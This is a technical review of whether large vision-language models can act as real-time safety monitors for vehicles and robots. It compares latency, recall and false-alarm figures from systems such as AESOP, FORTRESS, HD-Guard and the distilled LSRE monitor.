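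Inference takes 180 milliseconds, a small part of VLAlert's detection delay. The system runs once a second and warns the driver only after two positive updates in a row. If a danger appears just after an update, the two positives come one and two seconds later, so the warning can take 2.2 seconds including inference. Halving the inference time would save less than a tenth of a second.

Whether 2.2 seconds is too long depends on how early the danger becomes visible. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 221 recordings in which a driver using driver assistance had taken over for safety reasons. It gave a warning in the five seconds before the takeover in 89% of the recordings, on average 3.9 seconds ahead. In a larger test on dashcam videos, it flagged 88% of the dangerous videos at least once, but only 19% of the updates it flagged were correct. The rule requiring two flagged updates in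 a row would keep some of the false ones from the driver.

### Measurements in a car

A driving model has to share the car's computer with other software. In *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a test car with a server processor and a 48-gigabyte graphics card, then ran driving models alongside Autoware, an open-source driving system. One model, MindDrive, took 443 milliseconds on the bench and 546 in the car, or 23% longer. The slowdown was much smaller than in the electric van, where standard software nearly tripled one model's time.

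Another model, Orion, initially did not run in the car because it needs about 45 gigabytes of graphics memory and Autoware already occupied 7.8 gigabytes. The researchers moved the last layers of the language model to the main processor, which has its own memory. Orion then ran alongside Autoware and produced a new answer every 530 milliseconds.

The split also lets the graphics card start on one image while the main processor finishes the previous one. Hu and colleagues report that MindDrive's latency on the bench fell from 443 to 306 milliseconds, but 306 milliseconds is the time between answers. By the paper's formulas, each image still has to pass through both processors, at about 300 milliseconds each, so its answer arrives after about 600 milliseconds.

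For a monitor, the delay before an answer matters more than the number of answers per second. If a hazard appears just after the model has taken in an image, the unsplit version needs up to 443 milliseconds to reach the next image and another 443 to answer, or 886 in total. The split version needs up to 306 and 607, or 913 in total. Splitting the model makes driving smoother and frees memory, but it does not make the alarm earlier.

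### A semantic observer, from 25 seconds to half a second

Runwal and colleagues designed their observer as a monitor from the start, and their study is the most direct test of whether a large model can monitor fast enough. They report that a seven-billion-parameter VLM's processing time fell from about 25 seconds per image to about 0.5 seconds on the same RTX 5090 desktop card.

The 25-second time is a weak baseline. That card can generate a token from a 16-bit model of this size in about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 3,000 tokens in 25 seconds, and the task needs only one word. Most of the fiftyfold speedup probably reflects how inefficient the unoptimised version was.

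The paper's abstract attributes the gain to a faster method for one step of the computation, FlashAttention2, and to a 4-bit format called NVFP4. The measured 0.485 seconds, however, belongs to the version with ordinary 16-bit weights. The video test compared that version with an 8-bit format and with NF4, a different 4-bit format, and did not include NVFP4. It used clips from a British practice site for the hazard perception part of the driving test:

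| Weights | Hazard windows flagged (recall) | Normal windows flagged (false-alarm rate) | Precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 37.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8 bits | 50 of 66 (75.8%) | 81 of 180 (45.0%) | 38.2% | 0.787 s |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) | 28.0% | 0.436 s |

With NF4, the model flagged hazards and normal driving at nearly the same rate, so its alarms carried almost no information. It still had the highest accuracy of the three versions, 68.7%, because most windows were normal and it labeled nearly everything normal. A developer who compared only speed and accuracy would have chosen it over the two versions that worked.

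The 4-bit version lost recall and saved only 49 milliseconds. The small saving is consistent with 4-bit weights mainly speeding up the writing phase, since the observer writes at most three tokens. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one because converting the numbers back and forth took more time than the simpler arithmetic saved.

Compressing a model to 4 bits does not always do such damage. FlashDrive's 4-bit weights barely changed the predicted paths, but it used a different format from NF4 and kept the part that plots the path at 16 bits. When Runwal and colleagues tested two formats on still images, NF4 was the better one. The loss appeared only with video, so developers have to measure a monitor's recall again after every compression, on the kind of input it will receive in the car.

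The study sets three targets for the observer: precision of at least 80%, recall of at least 90%, and an answer within one second. It concludes that the system meets the precision target with 82.8% and misses the recall target by 13 points, but these results come from different experiments. The precision result is from the still images with NF4, where recall was 47.0%. The recall result, 77.3%, is from the video test with 16-bit weights, where precision was 37.8%. No tested setting came close to meeting both the precision and recall targets.

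The 82.8% precision is only slightly better than the 79% that a program would have reached by flagging every image, since 79% of the still images showed damaged roads. The model also flagged 168 of the 447 undamaged roads, a false-alarm rate of 38%. The authors do not propose to use the observer as the only safety layer. They plan to train it further on driving data and adjust its threshold.

The half-second answer also does not mean a half-second alarm. In the video test, a new five-second window began every 2 seconds. A hazard that appears just after one window closes has to wait for the next:

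2 s wait + 0.49 s inference ≈ 2.5 s

The paper recommends requiring several positive windows in a row before raising an alarm. With two, the alarm can take about 4.5 seconds, in which a car at 35 miles per hour travels 70 metres. For the bus first seen at 100 metres, an alarm after 2.5 seconds is early enough, but one after 4.5 seconds is just too late. Requiring two windows would also lower recall. If errors were independent, the model would flag both of two consecutive hazard windows only 60% of the time, and both of two consecutive normal windows 22% of the time. The windows overlap by three seconds, so the real figures will differ.

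Processing a window every half second would cut the longest wait for an alarm to 1 second, or 1.5 seconds with confirmation, but the card would be busy 97% of the time. In the video test, each window shared three of its five frames with the previous one, so reusing the results for those frames, as FlashDrive does, could free some of that time.

FlashDrive's driving model took four to five times as long on Jetson Thor, an in-vehicle computer, as on an RTX 5090. If the observer and VLAlert slowed by the same factor, the observer would need 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per answer on Thor, too long to keep up with one window every 2 seconds. VLAlert would need 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, nearly all of its one-second interval.

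### Where a large model is still too late

The second premise, that a large model answers too late, is true of only some hazards. The table compares the time the monitor has in the earlier examples with what the measured models could do at their typical speeds.

| Hazard | Time for the monitor | Can a large model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted motor command on a surgical robot | 1–2 ms | No |
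| Instrument 1 mm from soft tissue, moving at 20 mm/s | 24 ms | No |
| Obstacle 90 m ahead at 100 km/h | 0.25 s | Barely, on a workstation card |
| Obstacle 40 m ahead at 50 km/h | 1.3 s | On a workstation card, not on Thor |
| School bus 100 m ahead at 35 mph | 4.4 s | Yes, on board with a short answer |
| Dropped block on Raven II | 11–14 s | Yes |

No foreseeable optimisation would let a large model meet the budgets in the first two rows, because reading a single image takes longer than either allows.

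The next two rows depend on the hardware. On the workstation card, a version of FlashDrive without the path would take about 105 milliseconds per answer. Counting the wait for the previous answer to finish, it could respond within 210 milliseconds, which leaves 40 milliseconds for the camera and no time for confirmation or a slow answer. On Thor, the complete model takes 0.94 seconds per answer and up to 1.9 seconds with the wait, which is too late for the pallet. The measurements therefore support the premise for cars with today's in-vehicle computers when an obstacle leaves less than about two seconds to respond.

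A model running on Thor can be fast enough for semantic hazards that are visible for several seconds. Even at 1.9 seconds per answer, it could identify the bus and confirm that with a second answer before braking has to begin. A frontier model in the cloud is less suitable. Its median time for a recovery decision is 4.4 to 4.7 seconds, so about half of its answers or more would come too late for the bus, though a simple yes-or-no question should take less time. In surgery, a wrong duct about to be clipped is also a semantic hazard that is visible for several seconds.

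The models that are fast enough already have major limitations. They have four to ten billion parameters, write only a few words, and run on hardware that few cars carry. More than 60% of the observer's alarms were also false, and a faster chip would not change that. The class of a hazard can also change from one street to the next. The bus around a bend allows 0.6 seconds, so the model on Thor is again too late unless something faster has already slowed the car.

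## Using a slow model behind a fast detector

A fast detector can raise the alarm and put the machine into a state where it can wait safely, while the large model takes several seconds to decide what the machine should do next. Only the detector and the waiting behaviour then have to meet the deadline. This is the main objection to the argument, which assumes that the large model raises the alarm and that a late answer therefore delays the fallback.

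*AutoAgent0* already calls its VLM after a fast detector, but its simulator paused during the call, so nothing had to keep the car safe in the meantime.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) develops the design in full for drones and cars and calls it AESOP. Its fast stage only checks whether the robot has encountered anything like the current scene before, not whether the scene is dangerous.

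Before the robot goes into service, an object detector lists what it finds in images from normal operation. An embedding model turns each list into a vector, a long row of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. AESOP stores these vectors. During operation it does the same with each new image and looks for the closest match:

score = −(greatest cosine similarity between the new vector and any stored vector)

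Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. A familiar scene therefore scores close to −1, and an unfamiliar one scores higher.

The threshold comes from the stored observations. AESOP scores each one against all the others, leaving out the observation itself because it would match perfectly, and then sets

threshold = the smallest value q such that at least a share α of the stored observations score q or lower

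Suppose the store holds 20 observations and α is 0.95. The similarity between an observation and its closest match among the others is between 0.90 and 0.98 for 18 of them, and 0.86 and 0.79 for the last two. At least 19 of the 20 scores must be at or below the threshold, so the threshold is −0.86. A new scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.93 scores −0.93 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.71 scores −0.71, which is above the threshold, and triggers the alarm.

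The stored observation with a similarity of 0.79 would trigger it too. With α at 0.95, about one normal observation in 20 raises a false alarm by design. At ten images a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds. Although false alarms tend to come in clusters, a robot that waited several seconds after each would spend most of its time waiting. To limit false alarms to one a minute, the detector could flag only one normal image in 600.

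### Keeping the recovery paths open

An alarm starts the slow stage. A large language model receives the description of the scene and a list of possible fallbacks, such as landing in a grass field or parking lot. It picks a fallback or tells the robot to carry on.

While the model works, the planner has to make sure that every option on the list stays possible. Each fallback ends in a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can remain indefinitely, such as standing on the ground. The planner assumes that the answer takes at most K time steps and repeats the following cycle:

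1. In normal operation, it plans the robot's intended path and, alongside it, a recovery path to each available region. All of them start with the same control command, so the robot's next move never closes off its last way out.
2. It forces the recovery paths to be identical for the first K steps. They may separate only after that.
3. When the alarm comes, the robot follows the shared stretch. The planner recalculates at every step, with one step less to wait each time.
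4. When the answer arrives, the robot takes the chosen recovery path or returns to its task.

The shared stretch usually makes the robot slow down, because a fast robot soon passes the point where it could still turn towards either landing site. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the chosen region within a fixed time after the alarm. The proof assumes that the planner has at least one workable recovery path at the start, that its model of the robot's motion is correct, and that the answer arrives within K steps.

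### What AESOP achieved in 2024

The fast stage ran at nearly 20 images a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots. The object detector took 25 milliseconds and MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, took 28. GPT-4, queried through the cloud and writing out its reasoning, took 18.9 seconds, 357 times as long as the two combined. Models have become faster since. GPT-6 Astra took 4.4 seconds to make a recovery decision in *AutoAgent0*, and at that speed the ratio would be about 80.

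However, the 20 images a second and the best detection results belong to different embedding models. The researchers tested several on the simulated driving scenes with billboard stop signs and transported traffic lights that Elhafsi and colleagues had built:

| Fast stage | Anomalous images flagged (recall) | Normal images flagged (false-alarm rate) | Time for the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, 110 million parameters | 69% | 5% | 0.028 s |
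| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |

MPNet missed nearly a third of the anomalies. Mistral caught almost all of them, but Mistral and the object detector together process only about three images a second. Both results depend on corrected lists of objects. With the detector's uncorrected output, Mistral's accuracy was at most 70%. CLIP, an embedding model that works directly on images, flagged 86% of the anomalies, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when the store contained no images from the test routes, because it also flagged streets that merely looked new.

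The planner did better in 500 simulated drone flights, in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model chose a landing site. A drone that began to plan its recovery only after the model answered reached the site in 15% of flights. One that kept recovery paths ready but flew on normally while it waited reached it in 23%, and one using AESOP reached it in 100%. AESOP's result follows from the proof, since the simulation met its assumptions. The 23% result is more informative because it shows that having a fallback ready helps little if the robot flies past it during the wait.

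For flights with a real drone, the researchers sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times. The drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second. It diverted when another drone occupied its landing site. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, it slowed down, waited for the answer and landed as planned.

### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

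In AESOP, engineers choose the recovery regions. A drone over an unfamiliar city may need a landing site that nobody has listed. A language model's suggestion to land in a parking lot does not include the lot's location or whether people are standing in it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that addresses these questions before the alarm.

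During normal flight, a VLM looks for places that match a phrase such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" and marks them in the image, and the software stores their coordinates. Another large model lists general ways in which things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model then measures how close the description of any place comes to each of these failure modes, with thresholds calibrated on safe descriptions. After an alarm, only the comparison and the search for a path remain. On the drone, the steps took these times on average:

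| Step | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing points | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List failure modes | Before the alarm | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
| Compare a place with the failure modes | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

The quick comparison can recognize hazards that arise from a combination of things. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, it classed a person and a ladder as safe separately but flagged a person on a ladder as a risk of injury. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe descriptions caught and the share of safe ones passed, was 90%. The reasoning model o3-mini, queried on the spot, reached 87% and took about three seconds. However, the 90% was for the best of three embedding models, and the other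 two reached 73% and 66%. A different embedding model was best for boats, so developers would have to choose and test one for each robot.

Lists written in advance can also be incomplete. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) matched surveillance video against anomalies that a reasoning model had listed beforehand, and caught only 27% and 22% of the anomalies in two datasets. FORTRESS uses broad categories instead of particular events, which probably helps, but its tests used short descriptions that already named the relevant objects.

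A stored answer can also become outdated. A roof that was empty ten seconds ago may have people on it now, so FORTRESS checks the surroundings again as the drone approaches. *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for robot arms, reuses a VLM's verdict for dozens of control steps because each query takes 1.2 to 3.0 seconds. Reusing a "safe" verdict is riskier than reusing a landing site, because nothing prompts the robot to check the verdict again.

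FORTRESS leaves detection to a separate monitor, and its goals are stationary. Ganai and colleagues leave merging into a lane of moving traffic for later work. A car at 100 km/h would travel 36 metres during the 1.28 seconds of path planning alone.

### Judgements that expire

A slow model's decision is safer to reuse if it comes with conditions for discarding it. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, attach such conditions to a language model's decisions on a simulated motorway. For each manoeuvre open to the car, their software projects the next few seconds three ways: with traffic developing normally, with a nearby car braking hard or cutting in, and with an added hazard such as a blocked lane. The language model selects one of these futures. Its choice becomes a record with an expiry time, conditions that must stay true (for example, a gap of at least 12 metres ahead), conditions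 that cancel it (a time to collision below 2 seconds) and a fallback action. The software checks the record at every step and switches to a fallback when the record is no longer valid.

In their headline result, "effective lag" fell from 3.07 seconds to −0.01 when each choice stayed valid for four seconds instead of one. This lag is the time the model calls take minus the time the choice remains valid. Adding the validity time back gives about four seconds of model calls in both cases, so the model was no faster. If a hazard appears just after a choice, the model's next judgement still comes about four seconds later.

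*AutoMoT* (2026), a driving model, produces an action in 37 milliseconds when it reuses earlier reasoning and 117 milliseconds when it reasons afresh. The 37-millisecond figure therefore doesn't measure how long the model takes to recognise something new.

Between the slow model's judgements, the car depends on the expiry conditions in the record. These can refer only to the gap ahead, the time to collision and how far the traffic has departed from the forecast, so they cannot express that a school bus has put out its stop arm. They protect against the hazards that older monitors already handle, but a semantic hazard can go unnoticed until the next judgement.

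The test cannot show whether the method makes driving safer. Each setting had ten runs of 20 decisions, and there were no collisions with either the full system or a language model choosing every action directly. Qiu and Schotten claim no safety advantage. Longer validity also made the car more cautious, reducing its average speed from 73 km/h at one second to 69 km/h at four seconds and 50 km/h at twelve.

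### A fast stage that takes three seconds

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HD-Guard, which monitors household robots for dangerous actions, such as putting metal in a microwave. It pairs a fast nine-billion-parameter VLM with a slower 30-billion-parameter one. The fast model labels the scene green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once. Yellow raises the sampling rate from one frame a second to five and sends the most recent frames to the slow model, while the fast model keeps monitoring and can still stop the robot.

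The pair took 3.10 seconds on average, compared with 3.07 for the fast model alone and 6.25 for a single larger model. Adding the slow model took only 0.03 seconds more and raised the safety score from 18 to 25 out of 100. But the fast model alone takes about three seconds, while the paper puts the typical hazard at under a second.

All 438 test videos contain a hazard. HD-Guard raised the alarm in the best period, between the first visible sign of danger and 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, in only 15% of them. In 25%, the alarm came before any sign of danger, and in 32%, no alarm came before the harm. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's tendency to react early makes up for the computing time. But an alarm that comes early because the model misread a harmless scene is still a false alarm, and without safe videos the test cannot show how often the robot would stop unnecessarily.

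HD-Guard also lacks the protection during the slow model's delay that made AESOP's planner succeed. After the fast model gives a yellow label, the robot continues its task until the slow model answers or the fast model gives a red label. For example, a robot carrying a pan of hot oil towards a child would keep walking during the wait.

### When waiting works

**The fast stage has to catch the hazard.** The slow model examines only the scenes that the detector flags, and it can wrongly dismiss some of those. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 recommended a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies. If that figure also held on the road, AESOP would act on 85% of the dangerous anomalies with Mistral (0.95 × 0.89) and only 61% with MPNet. Zheng and colleagues require their fast filter to keep more than 95% of anomalies and accept extra false alarms in return. The design therefore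 still needs a small, fast predictor with high recall, which might be a distilled model.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A fleet that drives in Austin every morning has passed many stopped school buses. If those buses are in the store of normal observations, AESOP's detector can flag the next one only if its description includes the stop arm and the stored observations do not.

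**The machine needs a safe state to wait in while the slow model runs.** It must reach that state before harm occurs and be able to stay there until the model finishes. Choosing a safe action also takes time. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robot could switch to a safe action in 43 milliseconds, within its 50-millisecond control cycle. Finding the safe action closest to what it was doing disturbed the task less but took about 220 milliseconds. If no such state exists, a robot can act first and have a slower model review the action afterwards, as *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) proposes, but that helps only if the first action can be undone.

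**K has to bound the answer time.** AESOP's 4.3 seconds is a 95th percentile, so about one answer in 20 would take longer under the same conditions. That matters less when queries are rare. A car that raises three alarms an hour would get a late answer about once every seven hours. Sinha and colleagues had no late answers in their flights and left open what the robot should do about one.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats a timeout like a lost message in a control network, where the system keeps its previous setting. For a monitor, that setting may be to let the vehicle or robot continue, so a watchdog timer should start the most cautious fallback when K runs out. This works only if the same fallback is safe whatever caused the alarm.

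K may also shrink. The driving monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) gets more than ten verdicts a second from one hosted model, but it answers the narrower question of whether a planned path matches the driving model's written reasoning.

### On the motorway, at walking pace and in surgery

A car on a motorway can slow gently in its lane while it waits for the slow model's answer. The table's figures are for a car that starts at 100 km/h, brakes at 2 m/s² until the answer arrives and then, if the hazard is real, brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops. They leave out the time the brakes need to build up force.

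| Answer time K | Speed when the answer arrives | Distance from alarm to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 93 km/h | 93 m |
| 4.3 s (AESOP's drone) | 69 km/h | 138 m |
| 6.8 s (p95 of GPT-6 Astra in *AutoAgent0*) | 51 km/h | 163 m |

United Nations Regulation 157 requires a detection range of 90 metres at this speed, which is too short for any of the three. The car would have to brake at 5 m/s² almost immediately, and 4.3 seconds later it would be down to 23 km/h in moving traffic. By then the large model can do little except cancel a false alarm, after the car has already endangered those behind it. Sensors with the 150-metre range required for 130 km/h would, at this speed, allow the 4.3-second wait but not the 6.8-second one.

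Some freeway hazards allow more time. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. The car could safely follow the police vehicles at their speed for as long as the slow model needs. But the fast detector would still have to flag the roadblock before the car pulled out to overtake, even though a few slow police cars don't violate any distance rule.

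A car moving at walking pace (5 km/h) stops within 20 centimetres once the brakes act. It can usually stand still for seven seconds or even a minute, so a slow cloud model is fast enough unless the car has stopped on a railway crossing or in the way of an ambulance. Long waits also affect other people. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Even with enough time, the answer can be wrong, as the remote assistant's mistake in the Austin school bus case showed.

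A surgical robot that is holding tissue may fail all three conditions. A list of visible objects is the same whether a grip is secure or pulling too hard, so the fast stage would need force or motion signals instead of AESOP's descriptions. Holding still is often unsafe too. Suppose an organ moves 10 millimetres while the patient breathes in over two seconds. An arm that stays rigid uses up a 1-millimetre margin in 0.2 seconds, before a 4.3-second answer arrives. The arm would have to follow the tissue with a steady, light force, and AESOP's proof does not cover that because its equations describe the robot's motion and not the tissue's response. A time limit on the answer does not help if no single fallback is safe in every phase of the operation.

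FORTRESS suggests a partial remedy. Before the instrument closes, a large model could choose the waiting behaviour for the next step (hold, follow or release), so the robot already has it when an alarm comes. Nobody has shown that this works on tissue. The physical tests of AESOP and FORTRESS used drones and a walking robot, which did not have to keep hold of anything.

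## Distilling a large model into a small monitor

In distillation, a small student model learns before deployment to reproduce what a large teacher model computes. The student could be the whole monitor or a fast first stage in front of a slower model. Either way, its quality depends on what it copies from the teacher and how much of that a model its size can learn.

### What the student copies

The simplest method is to train the student to copy the teacher's verdicts. The teacher marks each scene "safe" or "unsafe", and the student trains on these hard labels as if a person had written them. This requires only the teacher's text output, so it works with commercial models available only through a cloud service. However, the student also learns the teacher's labeling errors. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes labels from VLMs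 as noisy and imprecise, especially in bad weather or when one object hides another, and trains two small detectors side by side to reduce the effect of these errors.

A hard label hides how sure the teacher was. Classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities. A student can copy these probabilities, an idea that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, credit to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues. The probabilities are often so lopsided that the smaller ones carry little weight in training, so developers first soften them with a temperature T:

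probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z stands for the logits. Suppose the teacher gives a picture the scores 6 for "stopped school bus", 4 for "ordinary bus" and 0 for "truck". At T = 1 the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 55%, 33% and 12%, and the student can learn that this school bus looks a good deal like an ordinary bus and a little like a truck. With q for the teacher's softened probabilities and p for the student's, a common training loss is

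L = a × (error against the true label) + b × T² × Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Softening weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² compensates for this. The weights a and b set how much the true labels and the teacher's outputs, respectively, influence the student's training.

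Training on soft labels helps less when the monitor only separates safe from unsafe, because each soft label is a single number. Soft labels still distinguish borderline scenes from clear ones, whereas the hard label is the same whether the teacher model gives danger a probability of 55% or 99%.

The student can also learn to match the teacher's activations, the numbers its hidden layers produce. *FitNets*, a 2015 paper, introduced this method, using the activations as "hints" for a thinner student, according to *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025). The loss is typically the squared difference between the two models' activations. Because the student has fewer activations per layer, a small extra network converts between the two sizes during training. Developers have to choose which layers to match, and there is no settled rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge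 Distillation* (2025) describes a variant in which the student learns to match the teacher's pattern of similarities between examples.

Models that write text pose a further difficulty, because a student trained on the teacher's finished answers never learns how to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The same problem affects any model that acts in steps. Song and Zheng explain that, in the worst case, the total error from small copying mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the error. A monitor mostly avoids this problem because its verdict does not change the next camera image, unless the verdict starts the fallback or the monitor reads its own previous verdict.

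On-policy distillation doesn't always produce a smaller model. *MOPDA* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve a model that looks for defects in factory products. The teacher and student have the same eight-billion-parameter design, and the teacher's only advantage is that it sees a verified analysis of each defect during training. This distillation may make the student more accurate, but it doesn't make it faster.

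A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments with language models in which, for a student of fixed size and training budget, better teachers helped at first and then made the student worse. Nobody has run this experiment for safety monitors, so a team that picks the newest frontier model as its teacher doesn't know whether a weaker one would work better.

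### Other ways to get a small model

Quantisation and pruning both shrink the existing network instead of training a new one. Pruning does this by removing weights or whole channels that contribute little. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that developers can combine these methods with distillation, for instance by distilling first and then quantising, but that the order matters because each step changes the model the next one starts from. Developers also need to measure recall again after each step, as the 4-bit semantic observer showed.

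A small model can also learn from people's labels without any teacher. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) trained compact VLMs this way in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, using 1,610 surveillance videos already labelled as normal or abnormal. A distilled monitor ought to beat a model trained this way. If a model of the same size does just as well with human labels, the large teacher's only benefit was to save some labelling costs.

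### How LSRE turns a VLM into a classifier

*LSRE*, by a group at Tsinghua University, comes closest to the monitor that the argument calls for. Its student learns three rules of the road: give way to emergency vehicles, follow the temporary layout of a construction zone, and stop for a school bus. Training takes place offline, on ten-second clips from the CARLA simulator with ten frames a second:

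1. The software sends every tenth frame to a VLM, together with the car's movement since the last labelled frame and the VLM's previous verdict. Each frame consists of four images that cover the car's surroundings. The VLM judges whether the scene is unsafe.
2. The nine frames after it take the same label.
3. A world model, a network that learns to predict what the car will observe next, compresses each frame into a latent state, a short list of numbers that also carries some memory of earlier frames.
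4. A small classifier learns to give each latent state a score, positive for safe and negative for unsafe.

Labelling one frame in ten cuts the queries per clip from 100 to ten, but it makes the timing of the labels less precise. If a bus puts out its stop arm just after a labelled frame, the student learns that the next nine tenths of a second are safe. Giving the VLM its previous verdict keeps the labels steady but can also make it repeat a mistake.

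The classifier's loss is

L = (1/N) Σ max(0, δ − yᵢ g(zᵢ))

where g(zᵢ) is the score of latent state zᵢ, yᵢ is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and δ is the margin by which the score should be on the right side of zero. (The paper gives the labels as 0 and 1, but a 0 would remove the score from the formula.) With a margin of 1, a safe frame costs nothing if it scores 1.4, costs 0.7 if it scores 0.3 and costs 1.5 if it scores −0.5. The VLM's confidence does not appear anywhere, so in the terms used above this is distillation from hard labels.

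On the road, neither the VLM nor its text is needed. The classifier scores the current latent state, and the world model then imagines the next 50 frames, or five seconds, given the car's actions. The classifier scores these imagined states too, and the software adds everything up:

V(zₜ) = g(zₜ) + γ g(zₜ₊₁) + γ² g(zₜ₊₂) + … + γ⁵⁰ g(zₜ₊₅₀)

The discount γ is at most 1, and lower values give less weight to the distant future. Suppose the current frame and the next 19 score +0.5 and the remaining 31 score −0.5. With γ = 1 the total is −5.5, and the monitor warns two seconds before the scene turns unsafe. With γ = 0.95 the total is about +3.6, and the monitor does not warn yet. A short danger can be lost in the sum, although the paper calls this value conservative. With γ = 1, one second at −1 surrounded by four seconds at +0.5 still gives a comfortably safe total. Taking the lowest score in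 the five seconds would be more cautious but would probably raise more false alarms.

Scores near zero fluctuate, so LSRE uses two thresholds. The verdict changes to unsafe only when the current score falls to the lower threshold, and back to safe only when it rises to the upper one. Between them, the verdict stays the same. With thresholds at −0.2 and +0.2, a score that varies between −0.1 and +0.1 doesn't change the verdict. Unlike a rule that requires three flagged frames in a row, this adds no fixed delay, so a sudden hazard that drops the score past the lower threshold triggers the alarm on the first frame.

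### LSRE against the large model

The comparison model was GPT-5-mini, which judged every frame through a cloud service. Each rule had two sets of scenes. The student had plenty of training clips for the first set but only ten for the second, which had a different look and layout. The figures are calculated per frame.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many training clips | VLM | 94.1% | 90.4% |
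| Many training clips | LSRE | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Ten training clips | VLM | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Ten training clips | LSRE | 81.3% | 87.4% |

On many clips, the student (LSRE) detected more unsafe frames than the VLM but was less accurate overall, so it must have wrongly flagged many more safe frames. The paper does not report false-alarm rates for these clips, but they can be calculated from the accuracy, the recall and the share of safe frames. LSRE wrongly flagged about 25% of safe frames in the emergency-vehicle clips, 15% in the construction clips and 6% in the school-bus clips, while the VLM flagged 2% or less in all three. Some of LSRE's false alarms may be early warnings, because frames shortly before a hazard count as safe. But higher recall with ten times the false alarms does not mean that LSRE has learned the rules better than the VLM.

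The evidence on speed is much clearer. LSRE had a median latency of 9.44 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 11.91, compared with 2,917 and 3,706 for the VLM. The ratio of about 300 somewhat overstates the gain from distillation, because the VLM's time includes network delay. The semantic observer of Runwal and colleagues, which runs a VLM locally, takes about 485 milliseconds. LSRE is about 50 times faster, on an older graphics card.

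These timings still came from a workstation graphics card. Even if LSRE took six times as long on Jetson Thor, as FlashDrive did, its 95th-percentile latency would be about 71 milliseconds, which fits between two frames at ten frames a second. The researchers timed only 100 answers, which is too few to rule out rare delays. Even if all 100 met a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the true share of late answers could still be as high as 3%, or more than 1,000 an hour. However, the student does the same amount of arithmetic for every frame and never generates a long answer, so engineers have a better chance of bounding its running time than a language model's.

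### Warnings before the hazard

On average, LSRE first flagged a hazard 2.5 seconds before its annotated start, and the VLM did so about 0.25 seconds before. The paper lists the VLM's overall lead as 52 milliseconds, which does not match its figures of 52, 248 and 455 milliseconds for the three rules. These leads are measured between frames and exclude computing time. The VLM runs in the cloud with 2.9 seconds of latency, so its alarm would reach the car more than 2.5 seconds after the hazard starts.

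Distillation may not explain the whole difference, because the VLM judged one frame at a time, while LSRE used a world model to look five seconds ahead. The same world model would also help a classifier trained on human labels. In a simulator, even human labels are unnecessary, because the program's state includes whether the stop arm is out. *LSRE* does not test such a classifier, so it doesn't show how much the VLM's teaching contributed. A VLM teacher should be useful on real video, where labels cost money, but *LSRE* leaves that for later work.

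The leads also look suspiciously long for such short clips. In the construction scenes, an average of only about 3.8 of the ten seconds were safe across both sets, and the average lead was 3.3 seconds, so the first flag must often have come near the start of the clip. Yet in the frame-by-frame test, the student flagged only 15% of the safe frames in one set and about a third in the other. A single stray flag early in the clip may have counted as the first warning, even if the monitor then returned to "safe". The two tests may also have used different signals, since the frame-by-frame test scores the present, while the paper's case studies count a detection when the five-second total crosses zero. Lead times would be more meaningful if the alarm had to stay on until the hazard began.

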